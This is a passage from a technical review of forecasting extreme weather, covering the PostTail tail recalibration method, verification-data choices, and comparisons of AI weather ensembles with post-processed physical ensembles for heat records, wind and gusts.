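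1 − F′(y) = p′ · [1 − s(z)], with z = [F(y) − F(t)]/[1 − F(t)]

Below the threshold, PostTail only rescales the distribution so that the total probability remains 1:

F′(y) = (1 − p′) · F(y)/F(t)

Suppose a raw forecast gives a 2% chance of exceeding 25 m/s and a 0.1% chance of exceeding 30 m/s. Past forecasts of 2% were followed by exceedances 4% of the time, so r(0.02) = 0.04. Within the raw forecast's tail above 25 m/s, the position of 30 m/s is

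z = (0.999 − 0.98)/0.02 = 0.95

The raw forecast implies that 5% of gusts above 25 m/s will also exceed 30 m/s. But if only 90% of past exceedances had an excess PIT value of 0.95 or less, then s(0.95) = 0.90 and the corrected share is 10%. The corrected chance of exceeding 30 m/s is 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%, four times the raw probability, because each map doubles the probability. Probabilities at lower speeds hardly change. For example, a 49% chance of a gust below 15 m/s becomes 48%.

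If both maps are exact, exceedances occur with the right frequency at each corrected probability, not just on average, and the excess PIT values are uniform. But PostTail uses the same severity map for every forecast, so the predicted size of an exceedance can still be wrong for both thunderstorms and winter storms if the two errors cancel.

In practice, PostTail estimates the occurrence map as a smooth curve with three coefficients:

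log(r/(1 − r)) = c + a · log p − b · log(1 − p)

The severity map mixes the observed shares of past exceedances with the uncorrected values. In the main tests, the observed shares had a weight of 0.9.

Shahroudi and Kull tested PostTail on eight public regression data sets, including house prices and concrete strength, and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of each. The table gives the average tail miscalibration of three versions of the same network, in percentage points.

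| Training loss | No recalibration | Global map | PostTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 17.4 | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| CRPS + weighted score | 16.6 | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| CRPS + tail penalty | 15.0 | 16.1 | 13.4 |

PostTail lowered the average miscalibration each time, but much of it remained. It beat the global map in 80 of 120 comparisons. When Shahroudi and Kull applied it to the network trained on the ordinary CRPS, the result beat the network trained with the tail penalty in only 23 of 40 comparisons. Recalibration therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for retraining, but not clearly better. PostTail slightly worsened both the CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS of the network trained with the tail penalty.

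These numbers are not directly comparable with the British wind results, because Shahroudi and Kull calculated tail miscalibration from the combined ratio R(u). Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues had found that a training penalty based on that ratio worked less well.

Neither of these 2026 studies tested its method on weather forecasts. Wind forecasts pose further difficulties, such as storms that affect many stations at once and upgrades that change the weather model's errors. A service with several warning levels would also have to fit PostTail separately at each level, and the results could be inconsistent. Wessel and Allen's method avoids this by correcting all the ranges together, but each range then needs enough observations of its own.

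### Learning a correction from few exceedances

The severity map depends only on past exceedances. Shahroudi and Kull give a bound on its error for independent cases. If the map uses the observed shares of m exceedances without any mixing, then with 95% probability its largest error is at most

√(log(40)/(2m))

This is 0.43 for 10 exceedances, 0.19 for 50 and 0.10 for 200. A year of daily data from one station contains about nine exceedances of its 97.5th percentile, which is too few to estimate the map precisely.

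In the worked example, suppose s(0.95) = 0.90 came from 50 exceedances, five of which had excess PIT values above 0.95. The 95% confidence interval for the true share above 0.95 is 3% to 22%. Even if the 4% chance of exceeding 25 m/s is right, the corrected chance of exceeding 30 m/s could range from 0.13% to 0.87%. The raw tail might also have been correct, because even then five or more such values would occur about 10% of the time.

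Shahroudi and Kull simulated this problem with 5 to 200 expected exceedances. When the original forecasts were already calibrated and there were only about five exceedances, PostTail increased tail miscalibration by 26 percentage points. Giving each estimated map a weight of m/(m + 50) and the uncorrected values the remaining weight reduced this increase to less than one percentage point. When the original forecasts had moderate errors, the same weighting turned a small deterioration into an improvement.

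With 50 exceedances, this rule gives the estimated maps half the weight. In the example, the chance of exceeding 25 m/s would become 3% instead of 4%, and the share of gusts above 25 m/s that also exceed 30 m/s would be 7.5% instead of 10%. The chance of exceeding 30 m/s would be 0.23%, roughly halfway between the raw 0.1% and the fully corrected 0.4%. Shahroudi and Kull chose 50 in advance for their simulations and do not recommend it as a general rule.

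A severity map based only on observed shares also leaves no probability above the highest excess PIT value in the archive, because the observed share there is 1. PostTail's weight of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the probability that the raw tail would give. Suppose the raw forecast gives a 0.02% chance of exceeding 33 m/s, which is at position 0.99 in its tail, and no past exceedance had an excess PIT value above 0.98. The corrected probability is 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.004%. PostTail would have doubled the chance of exceeding 25 m/s and quadrupled the chance of exceeding 30 m/s, but cut the chance of exceeding 33 m/s to a fifth. It would make that cut only because the archive contained no more extreme case. Wessel and Allen's isotonic maps would reduce the chance of exceeding 33 m/s to zero.

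A smooth severity map with few parameters would avoid this abrupt change, but its shape beyond the data would be an assumption, like the shape of a GPD. Pooling stations gives more exceedances, but many may come from the same few storms. The developer can also fit the correction at a lower threshold, where there are more cases, and leave the original model's tail above that threshold unchanged.

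## Post-processed physical ensembles compared with AI ensembles

The corrections described so far mostly apply to forecasts from models that solve the physical equations of the atmosphere. Some AI weather models now produce ensembles too, so a weather service can keep correcting its physical ensemble, switch to an AI ensemble, or combine the two.

### How AI weather models learn

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past analyses, usually from ECMWF's reanalysis ERA5. The network receives the analysis for one time and predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours later. Training adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to the later analysis. To forecast several days ahead, the network repeatedly uses its own prediction as the next input. Most AI models still need a physical model to help produce the first analysis, but they need little computation to run. *AI and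 physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model AIFS is ten times faster than its physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

Many AI models issue a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that hot air reaches a city and brings 40 °C, and an 80% chance that it misses and the temperature is 32 °C. The best forecast by this measure is 33.6 °C, which does not show that 40 °C is possible. In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.7, a perfect forecast of the mean exceeds 3 about 150 times less often than the observations do. Regression shrinks forecasts in the same way by design. This shrinkage is correct for a forecast of the mean, but misleading for someone who wants to know whether a threshold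 might be exceeded.

A probabilistic AI model produces many forecasts from different random numbers, so its members need not understate extremes. Google's WeatherNext2 was trained on the CRPS, which rewards an appropriate spread, so its members do not all converge on the mean. WeatherGen, the operational version of Google's GenCast, is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic weather. In the example, about a fifth of a good ensemble's members would reach 40 °C.

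### Record heat in 2022

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared these two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble and an EMOS version of it. They checked temperature forecasts over land for 2022, up to five days ahead, against ECMWF's operational analysis. They counted a temperature as a record if it was above the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell, month and hour.

The EMOS version used a normal distribution, fitted separately for each grid cell and lead time to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Its only predictors were the ensemble mean, the ensemble variance and the time of year. The table gives results for 72 hours ahead, except for the last row, which gives the range over all lead times. Skill is relative to the raw ensemble.

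| Measure | Raw ensemble | EMOS | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS skill, all temperatures | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Brier skill, 90th percentile | – | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| Brier skill, records | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Occurrence ratio, records | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | about 0.97 |
| Records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

For records, EMOS improved the Brier score two-thirds as much as WeatherGen did and nearly 60% as much as WeatherNext2 did. But the raw ensemble forecast too few records and post-processing made it forecast too many, while both AI ensembles forecast nearly the right number.

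EMOS missed about as few records as the AI ensembles, partly because it forecast too many, which the miss rate does not penalise.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues suspect that the normal distribution's tail is the cause, but the training may also have contributed. ECMWF upgraded its model between 2019 and 2022, so a variance fitted to the older version's errors could be too large for the newer one. The researchers also estimated the variance by regressing squared errors on the ensemble variance, which is faster than minimising the CRPS but more sensitive to a few large errors.

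This was a simple baseline. For German gusts, a neural network with many predictors had a CRPS about 12% lower than that of EMOS. The same reduction here would raise the skill of the post-processed physical ensemble from 14% to about 24%, almost equal to that of WeatherNext2. This is a rough extrapolation from a different variable, and a network could correct the AI ensembles too. Still, it suggests that the study compares AI ensembles with basic post-processing rather than the best available. Weather services also blend several models and use forecasters' judgement.

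The study covers one variable in one year, and many of its 795,818 record cases come from the same heatwaves. Results varied by region. WeatherNext2's Brier skill was above 30% in Asia, while WeatherGen's skill for records was only 1–2% in Australia and the southern extratropics. In South America, EMOS was about as good as the AI ensembles for records. Temperature varies smoothly in space and time, so these results may not apply to gusts.

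### Which data set counts as the truth

The operational analysis and ERA5 both depend partly on a weather model. The analysis has a 9 km grid and ERA5 has a 31 km grid, so they differ most over mountains and along coasts.

ERA5 and the operational analysis differ greatly on which cases are records. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 record cases and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Both counts used record levels from ERA5, so a valley that is always warmer in the finer operational analysis can break "records" without unusual weather.

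The choice affects the occurrence ratio as well as the counts of extreme wind. ERA5 has 22% fewer records, which would lower WeatherNext2's ratio from 0.97 to about 0.76 if the reduction were the same at every hour.

The rankings also change with the dataset used for verification. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles had better Brier scores for records than the raw physical ensemble at 84 hours but worse ones at 72 hours. They gave higher probabilities to records that occurred only in the operational analysis, and these forecasts counted as false alarms against ERA5. By contrast, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat the physical ensemble against ERA5 but was the worst model against the operational analysis.

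Post-processing depends on its training data in the same way. When Wessel, Spuler and colleagues trained and verified EMOS on ERA5, it had a better overall CRPS than both operational AI ensembles. EMOS trained on the operational analysis was no better than the raw ensemble in the same test. Much of the apparent difference between forecasting systems can therefore come from how well each has learned the peculiarities of the verification data.

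Station measurements provide a more independent check, although both analyses also use them. At 5,778 stations, with records defined from each station's own history, WeatherNext2's Brier skill over the raw physical ensemble was 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen's was 7% and 16%. This supports the AI advantage, but at 72 hours the advantage is less than half as large as when measured against the operational analysis. About half of the station records still exceeded every AI member, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. EMOS had been trained on the gridded analysis, so the test does not show what post-processing trained on station data would achieve.

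### Scores that allow for observation error

A score can also be corrected for errors in the observations. Let r₀ be the probability that the data show an event that did not happen, and r₁ the probability that they miss one that did. For a forecast probability f and a recorded outcome y, coded 0 or 1, the corrected Brier score is

(f − y)² + r_y · [(f − y)² − (f − 1 + y)²]/(1 − r₀ − r₁)

where r_y is r₀ if y = 0 and r₁ if y = 1. Suppose f is 10%, r₀ is 1% and r₁ is 50%. The score is 1.626 if the data show an event and −0.006 if they don't. When an event really happens, the data show it half the time, so the average score is 0.81. This is exactly the Brier score that the forecast would get with perfect observations.

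Wessel, Spuler and colleagues treated each data set in turn as the truth and the other as an imperfect observation of it. They let the error probabilities vary with the month and the forecast probability. After they corrected for these errors, the AI ensembles outperformed the physical one whichever data set was treated as the truth.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the score corrected towards ERA5 only estimates the score against ERA5, and calculating that score directly favoured the physical ensemble at the highest thresholds at 72 hours. The two results may differ because the correction used the same error probabilities for all grid cells, while the real disagreements are concentrated in certain places. This version of the corrected score is also not proper.

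### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution run, with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. For 2020, their data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land.

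All three AI models forecast 10-metre wind better than HRES over all cases. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data. They expect probabilistic AI models to have a similar problem because those models are trained on the same historical data.

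Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reply that this compares two different kinds of forecast, a mean and a single possible course of the weather. In their 2022 data, HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's physical ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, and its error in those cases was much lower. The mean of a physical ensemble also does poorly by this measure, so a poor result does not prove that a model cannot extrapolate.

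The linear growth in error doesn't prove it either, because the error of a correct mean forecast grows steadily without any cap. In the Gaussian example, such a forecast is on average 1.53 too low when the observation is 3 and 2.04 too low when it is 4. A single run with the same correlation is on average only 0.9 and 1.2 too low.

But the reply does not explain all of the results. Averaging should matter least at short lead times, when there is little uncertainty to average over, yet Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap there. They also tested cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. Because both forecasts are known in advance, a correct mean forecast should have the lowest squared error on these cases, but HRES still did better than GraphCast. There were far fewer of these cases, but the result suggests that GraphCast's forecasts of records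 were worse than a correct mean would be.

Zhang is also a co-author of the October 2026 study by Biegert and colleagues, which found that the ranking depends on the score. Their results for wind records in 2022, pooled over lead times from one to ten days, show how differently the models behave:

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Forecast records per observed record |
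|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |
| GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

Aurora seldom forecast a wind record but was usually right when it did. This is expected from a forecast of the mean, because when the mean of a roughly symmetric distribution is above a threshold, the chance of exceeding that threshold is more than half. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather also forecast few records, but most of the records they forecast did not occur, so their errors went beyond the underestimation of extremes that comes from forecasting the mean.

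Biegert and colleagues measured the information in each forecast separately from its miscalibration. HRES, GraphCast and Aurora contained similar amounts of information about record-breaking weather, and most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration. Post-processing can therefore remove much of the difference.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* applied such a correction, using isotonic regression on each model's 2020 forecasts at each grid point, and then calculated the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable, including wind speed, at every lead time. But the regression was fitted and scored on the same 702 forecasts, so the result measures potential skill. The 1.5° grid, with cells up to about 170 km wide, may also have removed details that HRES forecasts well. In the later comparison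 on a 0.25° grid, HRES was best at short lead times, and the differences for wind records shrank at longer lead times.

### Storm winds and gusts

The evidence on storms gives more reason for caution than the heat study does. *FastNet* (2025) examined an AI model's three-day forecasts of cases in 2022 with winds above 30 m/s at 850 hPa. The model predicted pressure near the storms reasonably accurately but tended to underestimate the winds.

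In tropical cyclone forecasts, errors in a storm's position and strength are also partly separate. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that ensemble members with larger track errors tended to have larger wind errors, but the correlation for AI models was only about 0.3 in 2021–2023, so a member can place the storm correctly and still get its winds badly wrong.

In *AIFS-TC* (2026), the raw AIFS forecasts had an average error of 71.1 knots (37 m/s) when cyclones intensified rapidly. A simple correction reduced this to 20.9 knots, about the same as the official human forecasts, though the corrected forecasts were still too weak on average. These cases include only cyclones that did intensify rapidly, so the improvement does not show how many false alarms the correction adds.

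For gusts, the forecast often does not exist. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of power outages, used a US archive of AI forecasts in which no model provides gusts. It substituted a formula:

gust proxy = w₁₀ + 0.5 · (w₁₀₀ − w₁₀)

where w₁₀ and w₁₀₀ are the wind speeds at 10 and 100 metres. With speeds of 12 and 18 m/s, the proxy is 15 m/s. This is less than the 17.8 m/s that ECMWF's gust formula gave for a 10-metre wind of 12 m/s in the earlier example. The proxy can still be a useful predictor, but a developer would need to relate it to measured gusts before using it for warnings. Leclerc and colleagues skipped the proxy and fitted their GEV distributions directly to Pangu-Weather's winds.

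### Correcting and combining AI forecasts

Methods designed for physical models also work on AI forecasts. *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (Trotta, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) applied the Australian weather service's existing system to the single-forecast version of AIFS without changing any settings. The system first removes the average error of the previous 30 days. It then turns the forecast into probabilities of exceeding each threshold, with intermediate probabilities for forecasts close to the threshold. For example, a forecast of 24 m/s might become a 40% chance of exceeding 25 m/s. Finally, it adjusts these probabilities to match recent observed frequencies.

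Post-processing improved AIFS forecasts of temperature, dew point and wind speed at 569 stations about as much as it improved physical forecasts. Adding AIFS to a blend of two physical forecasts improved the blend further, even where AIFS was less accurate than one of them. The test covered only 16 weeks, and the highest threshold in its reliability check was about the 90th percentile.

Raw physical ensembles sometimes perform better than raw AI ensembles. Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's two operational ensembles for 10-metre wind speed at 9,246 stations from July to November 2025, and the raw physical ensemble was substantially better at every lead time. After post-processing with EMOS or quantile regression, the gap was much smaller and mostly significant only at short lead times. The physical model's finer grid may explain part of its initial advantage.

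A blend works best when the ensembles in it make different errors. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) combined the AIFS ensemble with the Met Office's 2.2 km ensemble for the United Kingdom, giving 80% of the weight to the better ensemble at each lead time and 20% to the other.

For temperature, the blend of AIFS and the British ensemble beat both at every lead time, although the British ensemble was better than AIFS until day five. Results for wind speed were similar. Combining AIFS with ECMWF's global physical ensemble worked less well because their errors were too alike. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used the test data to choose which ensemble got the larger weight, which makes the blend look slightly better than it would in practice. Their highest threshold was only near the 90th percentile.

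Averaging calibrated probabilities generally does not give a calibrated blend. Trotta and colleagues found that their blend was less sharp than its components and suggested recalibrating it. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues recalibrated a blend with EMOS and found that correcting the forecasts both before and after blending improved accuracy.

AI ensembles also may not be calibrated for extremes. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) found several leading models uncalibrated for temperature and precipitation, especially for extremes, whereas the 2022 heat study found good tail calibration. The 2026 paper corrected the models' forecast intervals with adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the intervals after observations fall outside them and narrows them after a run of observations inside them. This method controls how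 often the intervals contain the observation over a long period, but they can still be too narrow in every major storm.
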